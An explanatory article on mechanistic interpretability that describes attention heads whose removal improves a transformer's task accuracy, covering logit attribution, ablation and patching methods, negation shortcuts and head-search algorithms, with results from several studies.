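# Attention heads and circuits that work against a transformer's intended computation

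## How one attention head can work against another

A competing head is an attention head in a transformer language model whose removal makes the model better at some task. Researchers usually remove heads to find the ones a model needs, so a head whose removal helps is unexpected. Such heads are not especially hard to find. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) tested three models of about three billion parameters each on four tasks covering arithmetic, programming and language understanding. For each of the twelve model-task pairs, they found a set of at most three heads whose removal raised accuracy on fresh questions by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points, without retraining.

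A part of the model can get in the way of the rest because a transformer assembles its answer by addition.

### Adding up to an answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. A transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has many attention heads, which run in parallel, and an MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer. An attention head reads from earlier positions in the text and writes the result to the current position. The MLP transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions.

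Attention heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the vector they work on instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a head adds stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them adds its negative. The heads within a single layer also make separate additions. Code usually stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, but multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding up the products gives the same total.

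For a model with L layers, then, the vector at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token, is

h = E + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L)

where E is the starting vector, Aᵢ is the summed output of the heads in layer i, and Mᵢ is the output of that layer's MLP. To turn h into scores, the model holds a fixed direction u(t) for each token t in its vocabulary and takes the dot product of the two. The result is the token's logit:

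logit(t) = u(t)·h = u(t)·E + u(t)·A₁ + u(t)·M₁ + … + u(t)·A_L + u(t)·M_L

Every component therefore makes its own positive or negative contribution to the score of every token, and these contributions can have opposite signs. Just before the scoring, however, layer normalisation rescales h by a factor that depends on the whole vector. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logits are a plain sum of contributions only if we hold that factor fixed.

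A single logit means little by itself, because a token's probability depends on how its logit compares with the others. To compare two possible answers, researchers use the logit difference, which is the logit of one minus the logit of the other. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and raising both logits equally doesn't change it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads, had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the repeated one, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because much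 of the rest went to words other than the two names, which don't affect the logit difference.

### A worked example

Zhou and colleagues use the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" as an illustration. "Mammal" would be a good answer and "frog" a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pathway combines "not" with "amphibian" and adds 3 to the logit of "mammal", while another relies on the association between "amphibian" and "frog" and adds 4 to the logit of "frog". Nothing else contributes to either logit.

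| Model (invented numbers) | "mammal" | "frog" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| "Frog" pathway removed | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| "Mammal" pathway removed | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intact model favours "frog" by 2.7 to 1, but without the "frog" pathway it favours "mammal" by about 20 to 1. The "mammal" pathway added the same 3 both times. Someone who saw only the intact model's answers would wrongly conclude that it cannot handle "not". Zhou and colleagues argue that real models fail on negation in a similar way.

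Removing both pathways at once moves the difference by only 1, although the two contributions were 3 and 4. Large opposing contributions can also produce a small net effect in practice. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave small models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to an unstated rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. In one model, Pythia-410M, he found a group of heads that supported the correct label and another that opposed it. Removing the supporting group lowered the logit difference by 0.25, removing the opposing group raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it virtually unchanged.

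The table doesn't account for changes in later components, which read the residual stream and can write something different when an early contribution is deleted. If a later head responds to the removal of the first pathway by adding 1 to "frog", the difference after removal is 2, not 3. Researchers call it self-repair when later components offset a removal like this. A clear example occurs in GPT-2 small, where some heads copy the right name into the output mainly when the heads that normally do so are missing. Self-repair distorts some measurements more than others. In Wang's six combinations of model and task, the effect of removing both groups differed by at most 0.09 from the sum of the separate effects, so the sum was a good approximation there.

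### Circuits and ablation

Wang, Variengien and colleagues treat a model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They define a circuit as a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. For the sentences about Mary and John, they traced a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last set copies the remaining name to the output. That procedure is the intended computation for the task, meaning the one that gives the right answer across all the examples as the investigator defines them.

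Ablation is the basic tool for testing such claims. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes it as removing a head, measuring how performance changes, and inferring whether the behaviour needed that head. One way to remove a head is zero ablation, which sets its output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found this noisy, and suggested that later layers may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name belongs in this place but not which name it was. The two methods can give different results. In the amphibian example, if the "frog" pathway adds 1 to "frog" on average over the reference sentences,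 mean ablation leaves that 1 in place and gives a logit difference of 2, compared with 3 under zero ablation.

Whether a head appears to work against the intended computation also depends on the score. Two heads in GPT-2 small, numbered 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), reliably write against the correct name, and the logit difference rises when the experimenters replace their direct contributions. By logit difference, then, they compete with the intended computation, but they can hardly affect accuracy, since the model already ranks the right name first 99.3% of the time. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. In one of Wang's 2026 experiments, removing the supporting and opposing groups together lowered the average logit difference by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. This is possible because a shift in logit difference, whatever its size, affects accuracy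 only if it changes whether an answer is correct.

### Competing with what?

Whether a head counts as "competing" depends on the task. Removing the six heads that opposed the correct label in Pythia-410M raised accuracy on the labelling task from 54.6% to 61.4%. But the same heads helped when Wang gave the model prompts asking for antonyms, where removing them lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56.

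A head that lowers scores isn't necessarily competing. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a task that also has a correct name and a repeated one, and finds heads in fully trained models that help by lowering the repeated name's score. After "John gave a drink to", a head helps if it lowers the score of "John" and competes if it lowers the score of the correct answer, "Mary".

The "intended" computation is the one the investigator has in mind. Training adjusted the model to reduce its average next-token loss over an enormous amount of text, not its loss on one kind of sentence. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so confident mistakes produce large losses. A model that puts 99% on a wrong token leaves at most 1% for the right one and incurs a loss of at least 4.6. If it had put 70% on the wrong token, the loss could have been as low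 as 1.2. Wang, Variengien and colleagues speculate that heads 10.7 and 11.10 hedge the model's predictions for this reason. If so, the heads help reduce the training loss, and they seem counterproductive only when judged on a task that the model almost always gets right.

A shortcut head is a competing head that researchers have shown to promote an answer from a surface cue, such as an association between words or a position in the text. Ablation alone cannot establish this, because it measures what happens without the head and not what the head was computing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results. The heads they removed are competing heads for the tasks they studied, but whether any of them is a shortcut head remains unknown.

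### Four explanations for a gain

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a few heads raised accuracy, but zeroing more made it collapse. The paper attributes the gain to circuits competing for resources, but says this explanation needs more research. An improvement after ablation has at least four possible explanations.

The head may rely on a shortcut. In the "frog" case, it responds to a cue that often goes with the right answer in ordinary text but points to the wrong one in this example.

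The head may also do a useful job that happens to hurt performance on the chosen task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 over a broad sample of ordinary text and found that it mostly performs copy suppression, lowering the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. This reduces the model's overall loss, so deleting the head to improve performance on the name task would do more harm than good.

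A third possibility is that training made the head a compromise between conflicting tasks, so that it suits none of them perfectly. Elhage and colleagues found a small example in one-layer models. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in", because the head computes where to attend separately from what to write. This error doesn't necessarily make it a competing head, since it may raise "mind" just as much. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for a simplified attention model, that training on conflicting tasks can produce a head whose removal helps one task and harms the other. They do not claim that this explains the gains in their real models.

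Finally, the gain may be an artefact. When several hundred heads are tested on a limited set of examples, some will seem harmful by chance. Zeroing a head also puts the network into a state that did not occur in training, and the change in score may reflect that disturbance. The code may also fail to remove the head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects the program measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation.

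Some of these explanations can be true together, but they lead to different predictions, and the procedure for investigating a competing head is meant to distinguish them. The investigator first checks whether the model computes the right answer before something overrides it, then searches for the heads responsible. If the gain from removing a head is an artefact, it should shrink or vanish on held-out examples, under another form of ablation, or when compared with the effect of removing randomly chosen heads. If the gain survives, the investigator can change the suspected cue without changing the correct answer, and a shortcut head's output should follow the cue. If the head performs copy suppression, removing it should raise the loss on ordinary text. If the head reflects a compromise, removing it should harm performance on some other task.

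## Checking whether the right answer is computed and then overridden

A model that completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog" may never have computed that the answer must not be an amphibian. Alternatively, some components may have computed this, but the "frog" association outweighed them. Searching for competing heads makes sense only in the second case, because removing components cannot bring out an ability the model lacks.

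The negation study by Zhou and colleagues, the source of the amphibian prompt, shows in detail how to distinguish the two cases. The researchers tested six open-weight models of about seven billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma-2, Mistral-v0.1 and OLMo2). All were base models, which are pre-trained on general text but not tuned to act as assistants. The researchers wrote 81 factual questions with answers, used GPT-4 to expand the set to 162, and phrased each question in four ways, for a total of 648 entries.

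### Sensitivity without accuracy

Each entry holds two prompts that differ by one word. The positive prompt, P₊, is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", with the answer "frog". The negative prompt, P₋, has "not" in place of "indeed", with an answer such as "dog". Let D(P) be the logit difference on prompt P, taken as the negative prompt's answer minus the positive prompt's (here, "dog" minus "frog"). The study's measures follow from it:

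- negative accuracy = share of entries where D(P₋) > 0
- positive accuracy = share of entries where D(P₊) < 0
- sensitivity = share of entries where D(P₋) > D(P₊)

Accuracy depends on which answer has the higher score, while sensitivity depends only on whether "not" moves the scores in the right direction, even if the wrong answer still scores higher. Two entries with invented numbers show how the measures can differ.

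| Entry (invented numbers) | D with "indeed" | D with "not" | Shift | Answer to the "not" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian: "dog" against "frog" | −6 | −1 | +5 | wrong |
| Country in Asia: "Peru" against "Japan" | −4 | +2 | +6 | right |

Sensitivity here is 100% and negative accuracy is 50%. The six real models had similar results, with sensitivity above 95% and negative accuracy between 45.2% and 57.6%, which is close to chance.

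The result doesn't depend on the choice of "dog" as the answer. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits over several acceptable answers on each side, negative accuracy was 52.8% to 64.2%, positive accuracy at least 88.7% and sensitivity at least 97.1%. They also replaced the two answers in each entry with arbitrary tokens, 500 times for each model, to measure the average shift expected by chance. Fewer than one draw in 500 matched the shift for the real answers.

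High sensitivity rules out the simplest kind of missing ability, in which "not" has no effect on the model's output. It doesn't show that the model computes what "not an amphibian" refers to, since a word can shift the scores in a consistent direction without that computation. GPT-2 small may be an example. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) measured how the log-probability of a single target word changed between an affirmative sentence and its negation, and traced the model's response mostly to heads in layers 4 to 6. Zeroing those heads raised the score on the researchers' own sentences but slightly lowered it on a public set of 360 pairs, so the heads affect the model's response to negation in a direction that depends on the sentences. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues report that the same model performs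 almost at random on synthetic negation problems, and they conclude that models this small don't encode the logical operation.

They may be right about GPT-2 small, but near-random accuracy alone can't settle the question, because Llama-3.1-8B also scored only 50.5% on the negative prompts. Showing that a model overrides the right answer requires evidence that the answer exists somewhere inside the model.

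### Attention sinking

Zhou and colleagues looked for that evidence by cutting off the late attention heads and running the rest of the model. Their method, attention sinking, restricts which positions a head can read from.

A head at the last position normally gives a weight to every token so far. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted average of the information it reads from those tokens. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on "amphibian", 30% on the first token of the text and 10% on the current token. Sinking blocks every token except the first and the current one, so their weights grow to 75% and 25%. The head still adds something to the residual stream, but it can no longer read anything from "amphibian".

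The first token is a good place to redirect a head's attention because it comes before the other words, so its vector holds no information about them. Heads in trained models also often put much of their attention there when there is nothing useful to fetch, a pattern called an "attention sink". A head restricted to the first token is therefore in a fairly ordinary state, which is not always true of a head whose output has been set to zero.

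Sinking also avoids an ambiguity in activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. If copying a head's output from the "indeed" prompt into the "not" prompt changes the answer to "frog", the cause could be either the loss of information about "not" or the addition of information about frogs. Sinking doesn't use a second prompt, so only the loss can be responsible.

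In the cumulative form, the experimenter sinks every head from a chosen layer to the last, at the last position only, and leaves the MLPs running. The experimenter repeats this for each starting layer. Starting too early should stop the information about "not" from reaching the last position, and starting too late should leave the shortcut in place. If the model computes the right answer before the shortcut overrides it, negative accuracy should peak in between.

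### The right answer before the last layers

It did peak in between in all six models. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 50.5% to 67.8% and Mistral-7B from 45.2% to 65.9%. The table gives each model's best result and its best result from a related method, the logit lens.

| Model | Layers | Best layer to start sinking | Negative accuracy, sinking | Best logit-lens layer | Negative accuracy, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
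| Llama-3.1 | 32 | 17 | 67.8% | 30 | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 23 | 65.4% | 24 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 | 36 | 28 | 64.2% | 25 | 59.6% |
| Gemma-2 | 42 | 27 | 66.1% | 27 | 59.7% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 32 | 18 | 65.9% | 17 | 61.6% |
| OLMo2 | 32 | 21 | 68.7% | 21 | 61.6% |

The logit lens takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer, applies the model's final normalisation, and scores the vocabulary as if that layer were the last. This amounts to deleting the outputs of all later MLPs and attention heads from the sum that makes up the final vector. Sinking keeps the late MLPs, and it did better than the logit lens in every model, by 4.3 points in Mistral and by 14.2 in Llama. A natural explanation is that the late MLPs help process negation, turning an intermediate result into an answer.

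The lens may also be inaccurate in the middle layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it produced no plausible predictions for some models, and that even where it seemed to work, the same feature could be represented differently in an early layer and in the final one. For one text, the lens gave nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but a version with a trained correction for each layer gave interpretable predictions there. Finding the right answer in a middle layer is useful evidence, but if the lens doesn't show it, the answer may still be there in a form that the final scoring step can't decode.

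In the sweep over starting layers, positive accuracy was already close to its normal level at the layer that was best for negative accuracy. If sinking had raised negative accuracy by damaging the model's knowledge of amphibians, positive accuracy should have dropped. The late heads contribute only a little to the positive answers.

This control is limited because the model usually favours the correct answer on positive prompts by a wide margin. In the amphibian entry above, a flat push of 2 towards "dog" on both prompts would correct the negative answer by changing −1 to +1, but the positive answer would stay correct because −6 would only rise to −4. The same pattern would appear if the late heads promoted "frog" regardless of "not", which is roughly what the shortcut account claims. The high accuracy on positive prompts therefore fits that account, and evidence that the model handles "not"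 properly has to come from before the late heads.

The accuracies in the table are also somewhat inflated, because each is the maximum over all starting layers, and the best layer was chosen on the same prompts used to measure accuracy. With 648 prompts, the standard error is about 2 points, or about 4 if the four phrasings of a question are counted as one. Gains of 17 and 21 points are too large for selection to explain, and the best layers of all six models fall in the second half of the network. But the model that began at 57.6% may have gained as little as 6.6 points, and that gain would need to be checked on held-out prompts.

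Even if the results are taken at face value, the models still got 31% to 36% of the negative prompts wrong after sinking, on a choice between two answers. Llama's error rate fell from 49.5% to 32.2% and Mistral's from 54.8% to 34.1%, so the late heads account for a little over a third of the errors in each. Zhou and colleagues are more positive in their summary for general readers, where they write that disabling the shortcut shows that the model can reason about negation correctly. The late heads' true share of the errors may be larger, because cumulative sinking restricts 512 of Llama's 1,024 heads, probably including some useful ones. The researchers expect that sinking a narrower range of layers could correct more errors.

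### When the shortcut appears in training

A negative accuracy of about 50% could mean that the models have no consistent preference on negative prompts, or that a learned preference for the positive answer cancels much of the effect of "not". To find out which, Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo2 saved at different points in pre-training. Negative accuracy fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. An untrained model should not favour "frog" over "dog", so the early fall points to a learned preference for the positive answer. The model was already sensitive to "not" early in pre-training.

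The order makes sense if the association between "amphibian" and "frog" is easier to learn than the meaning of the whole phrase. But the curve describes the model's answers, so it can't show when particular heads formed. Zhou and colleagues say only that the shortcut heads could have formed early. They tested base models, which shows that the problem exists before any tuning for conversation.

### Building a representation of "not Y"

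If the late heads override something, earlier layers should contain a computation that produces the right answer, and disrupting that computation should make the model perform worse. Zhou and colleagues traced such a computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They use Y for the negated phrase, such as "an amphibian".

In the first few layers, attention carries information about "not" to the position of Y. By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at that position whether the prompt contained "not" or "indeed". A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested which attention layers affect the answer, this time sinking a small window of layers instead of every layer after a given point. In Llama, sinking a window around layer 14 sharply reduced negative accuracy, sinking one around layer 17 raised it, and sinking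 much later layers made little difference. The layers that support the right answer are therefore only about three layers before those that work against it. Activation patching, with attention outputs copied from the "indeed" prompt, also showed that the middle layers matter.

To find out what these layers pass on, the researchers applied the logit lens to the attention outputs at the last position. For "not gas", the outputs raised the score of "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" they raised "inland". A language model then checked the ten most strongly promoted tokens in each layer from 10 to 18, and in more than 80% of prompts it judged at least one of these 90 tokens to be related to "not Y". Some matches would occur by chance among that many tokens, but chance would not explain why they were most frequent at layer 14, where sinking did the most damage.

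In just over 30% of prompts, the annotator found that the same outputs lowered the scores of words related to Y itself, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models both construct a representation of "not Y" and suppress Y, and that construction contributes more.

MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 then turn the representation into specific answers. The researchers identified these MLPs by comparing how much each component contributed directly to the logit difference in the two prompts. To see what these MLPs added, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a component's output into a small number of learned directions. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one direction promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The evidence for this last stage is weaker than for the others, because the researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and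 found directions that promoted suitable answers in only 8.

Studies of other models describe a similar route. *How Language Models Compute Negation* found that in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, negation first combines with information about the relation, such as "capital of", and reaches the last position in the middle-to-late layers. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found the same in Gemma 3-12B with questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Patching the direct path from "not" to the last position moved the preference between the two answers by only 1.3% of the gap in preference between the negated and the ordinary question. Patching the path through words like "the capital of" moved it by up to 21.9%.

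Yoon and colleagues give a different account of the end of this route, in which the model weakens its retrieval of "Madrid", keeps the information that the answer should be a city, and promotes a stock alternative such as "Paris". Within a category, the MLP neurons they studied promoted much the same alternatives whatever the original answer was, so the model doesn't seem to build each alternative from the excluded answer. The accounts may differ partly because of the prompts, since "not a gas" describes a class with obvious members, whereas "not the capital of Spain" allows almost any city.

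### Overridden, or too weak?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a separate shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues argue that the negation mechanism itself is active but too weak. Yoon and colleagues asked eight models ordinary questions, then asked negated versions of the ones the models had answered correctly. Depending on the model, 37.4% to 71.1% of the answers stayed the same. Among recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%.

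The researchers compared cases where Gemma 3-12B handled "not" successfully with cases where it failed. One head reads the tokens that identify the original answer, such as "Spain". Its attention to these tokens fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in the successes, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% in the failures. The researchers then tried to repair 606 failures. Blocking five such heads from reading the answer tokens left 94.9% of the answers unchanged, while doubling the effect of "not" on 256 MLP neurons left 58.6% unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the tuned version of a model Zhou and colleagues used, the figures were 97.2% and 63.7%.

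A successful repair doesn't show whether the shortcut is too strong or the negation mechanism is too weak. In the earlier example with "mammal" and "frog", deleting the "frog" pathway changed the logit difference from −1 to +3. Doubling the "mammal" pathway instead would change it to +2. Both repairs work, and both explanations fit the same sum of +3 from the "mammal" pathway and −4 from the "frog" pathway.

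If a strong shortcut causes the failures, the wrong answer should have more support in them than in successes, whereas if a weak mechanism causes them, "not" should have a smaller effect. The attention figures fit a weak mechanism better, and the five heads' reading of the answer tokens did not give the original answer more support in failures than in successes in any of four models. But models repeated an answer more often when they had initially been more confident of it, so stronger support from elsewhere may still contribute.

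The results also don't rule out Zhou and colleagues' shortcut. Yoon and colleagues cut off five heads that already attend less to the answer when "not" is present, while the shortcut account depends on late heads that don't respond to "not". The two groups also used different prompts and mostly different models. Both found that models process negation even when they answer wrongly, and since sinking removed only about a third of the errors in Llama and Mistral, a weak negation mechanism could explain many of the rest. Running the sinking experiment on Yoon and colleagues' failed questions would test both accounts on the same cases. For arithmetic with written-out steps, a comparable check removes a number from the steps to see whether the model can still calculate it.

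Some failures fit neither description well. The model tends to fall back on a stock alternative, so it is likely to fail when that alternative is the answer it should avoid. If its usual reply to "What is not the capital of …?" is "Paris", the mechanism that helps it answer correctly about Spain will push it towards the wrong answer about France. Yoon and colleagues found that, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, models changed their answer less often when the stock alternative matched the original answer than when it didn't. Strengthening the mechanism could make such errors worse, and deleting a late shortcut would not remove their source.

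## Searching for heads whose removal improves a task

Zhou and colleagues restricted half of Llama's heads at once, which showed that the shortcut is in the later layers but not which heads are responsible. To find individual heads, researchers measure what each head writes, exchange its output between two runs of the model, or remove it. These methods require anywhere from one run per prompt to hundreds of runs over thousands of questions.

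### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution relies on the final vector being a sum. A single run supplies the output o of every head at the last position, and the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

[u(right answer) − u(wrong answer)] · o

where u(t) is again the fixed direction for token t. A negative value means that the head favours the wrong answer. In the amphibian example, the "frog" pathway would score −4. The version of this formula in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats the final layer normalisation as a linear map, so the scores are approximate.

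The scores leave out a head's effects through other heads. A head that makes a later head attend to the wrong word can cause an error and still have a direct contribution near zero. A component's direct contribution can also overstate its total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how Chinchilla, a large model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. Direct contributions from 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for almost all of its performance. But when the researchers replaced each component's output and let the change carry through the rest of the model, the two components with the largest direct contributions had significantly smaller total effects.

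### Activation and path patching

Activation patching costs roughly one run per head for each pair of prompts. The copied output comes from a "clean" prompt and goes into a run on a "corrupted" prompt that has a different answer. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of small models that predict a property of elliptic curves, puts the result on a standard scale:

score = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

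Here D is the logit difference. A score of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean value, and 0 means it has no effect. A competing head can have a negative score. For example, if D is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and inserting a head's clean output moves it from −4 to −6, the score is −0.25.

Patching detects only heads whose output differs between the two prompts. Suppose a late head adds 4 to the logit for "frog" after both "indeed" and "not". Copying its output from one run to the other changes nothing, so it scores 0, although deleting it would correct the answer. Patching can find such a head only if the prompts also differ in the cue it responds to, such as the word "amphibian".

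*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out that activation patching doesn't show whether a head affects the logits directly or through later components. Path patching separates the two effects by letting the change reach only a chosen destination, but it requires four runs per path. Experimenters usually search backwards from the logits. They first patch the path from each head to the logits, select the heads with the largest effects, and then patch the paths from earlier heads into those.

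Wang, Variengien and colleagues found heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small, the two that lower the correct name's logit, in the first step of such a search. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a different input, and only a few heads in the final layers had much effect. This method, called path patching, has less advantage over reading component outputs straight through to the logits when only the direct route matters. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the two methods, and the results differed only in magnitude.

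Attribution patching is an approximation that takes less compute. It estimates the effects for all heads at once using gradients, which give the rate at which the score changes for a very small change in a component's output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes it as a first-order estimate and cites a known weakness with saturated attention. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token barely responds to a small change, so its gradient is close to zero even if a full replacement would redirect its attention.

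All these forms of patching require matched prompts, which are hard to write for varied questions. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) give the example of two maths benchmark problems that probably wouldn't fit a single template, one about an infinite sum of cosines and the other about complex roots. Ablation needs only a set of questions and a way to score the answers, so researchers can use it on ordinary benchmarks.

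### The two-stage search

Testing the removal of one head at a time is feasible, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads (28 layers of 24), which form 225,456 pairs and about 50.4 million triples. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter test combinations only of heads that look promising when removed individually. Their algorithm takes a model, a task, a discovery set and a test set, and is limited to ten candidate heads and three removals.

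1. Define the gain from removing a set of heads as the altered model's accuracy minus the intact model's. Removal means zero ablation at every position.
2. Define the damage as the number of questions that the intact model answers correctly and the altered model answers wrongly.
3. Rank sets by their gain on the discovery set. Settle ties by lower damage, then higher accuracy, then fewer heads, then the order of the heads in the model.
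4. Remove each head alone and score the model on the discovery set. This takes 672 runs through the questions.
5. Keep the ten highest-ranked heads.
6. Form every set of one, two or three of them. The ten single heads already have scores, so this leaves 45 pairs and 120 triples to run.
7. Choose the highest-ranked of the 175 sets and freeze the choice.
8. Run the altered model and the intact model on the test set, and report the gain.

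The search takes 837 altered runs through the discovery set, or about 1.7 million answers for the 2,000 arithmetic questions. SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5-3B, with 576 heads each, need 741.

When two removals give the same gain, the damage rule selects the one that breaks fewer answers. If removing one head repairs 20 answers and breaks none, while removing another repairs 60 and breaks 40, both gain 20 answers and the algorithm picks the first head. The accuracy rule has no effect, because two sets with the same gain over the same intact model also have the same accuracy.

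The first stage can exclude heads whose removal helps only in combination. Suppose one head promotes the wrong answer and a second takes over when the first is removed. Removing either alone achieves little, so neither may reach the top ten, although removing both would help. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter therefore caution that a beneficial set could exist even if the search fails to find one. They also say they have not adequately tested how much the chosen sets vary with the discovery questions.

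### Which gains exceed sampling error

The four tasks are arithmetic, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation) and MBPP (writing short Python programs). The table gives the held-out results in percent and percentage points. The standard errors are calculated from the accuracies and test-set sizes, as if the two versions of the model had answered separate samples of questions.

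| Model | Task | Test questions | Intact | Heads removed | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 1,000 | 70.40 | 83.50 | 13.10 | 1.9 |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.57 | 84.92 | 2.35 | 0.9 |
| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.75 | 77.05 | 1.29 | 0.6 |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 500 | 50.40 | 52.00 | 1.60 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic | 1,000 | 89.50 | 90.90 | 1.40 | 1.3 |
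| Qwen2.5-3B | BoolQ | 3,270 | 80.21 | 82.35 | 2.14 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.02 | 76.66 | 1.63 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MBPP | 500 | 60.40 | 62.20 | 1.80 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 1,000 | 68.00 | 74.30 | 6.30 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BoolQ | 3,270 | 78.72 | 81.25 | 2.54 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HellaSwag | 10,042 | 71.64 | 73.78 | 2.14 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MBPP | 500 | 47.80 | 53.00 | 5.20 | 3.2 |

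SmolLM3 makes 44% fewer arithmetic mistakes, a gain of about seven standard errors, and Llama's arithmetic gain is about three. The BoolQ and HellaSwag gains are small, but all six exceed two standard errors because those test sets are large. Qwen's arithmetic gain and the three MBPP gains do not exceed two standard errors. On MBPP, SmolLM3 writes eight more correct programs out of 500, and Qwen writes nine more.

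Both versions of each model answered the same questions, so the uncertainty depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. If removal repairs r answers and breaks b, the net gain is r − b and its standard error is roughly √(r + b). SmolLM3's eight extra programs would be fairly convincing if removal had repaired 12 and broken 4, for a standard error of 4. With 30 repaired and 22 broken, the gain would be the same but the standard error would be about 7. Llama's 26 extra programs exceed two standard errors as long as fewer than 169 of the 500 results changed, which seems likely.

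The evidence that some removals help is stronger than the evidence that the smallest gains are real. All twelve results are positive, which would happen about one time in 4,000 if the chosen removals were equally likely to help or hurt on fresh questions.

### Ranking heads by their attention patterns

Another approach ranks the heads before removing any. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* does this for StarCoder2, a family of code models, on Java completion tasks such as predicting the end of a line or the text of a string. The researchers sorted each head's attention patterns into clusters and trained a classifier to predict from them whether a completion would be correct. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. They then computed SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs, to estimate how strongly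 each head's pattern indicated a correct or an incorrect completion.

For each task, the researchers took 1,000 completions that the model got right and 1,000 that it got wrong. They zeroed between one and 800 heads, starting with those that had the most positive or most negative values. Removing a few heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model. The largest net gain for strings was 112, in the 3-billion-parameter model.

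Removing more heads made performance collapse. For the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened after 100 to 400 removals, depending on the task and on which end of the ranking was removed first. The model then got every completion wrong. Removing random heads, or heads with values near zero, caused a more gradual decline, so the ranking identifies influential heads.

Ranking heads by their attention patterns doesn't reliably identify the ones that work against the task. Accuracy on line endings rose when the researchers removed a few heads from either end of the ranking, including heads whose patterns pointed towards correct completions. An attention pattern may indicate that a completion is easy without helping to produce it. Finding the harmful heads still requires removing them and measuring the result.

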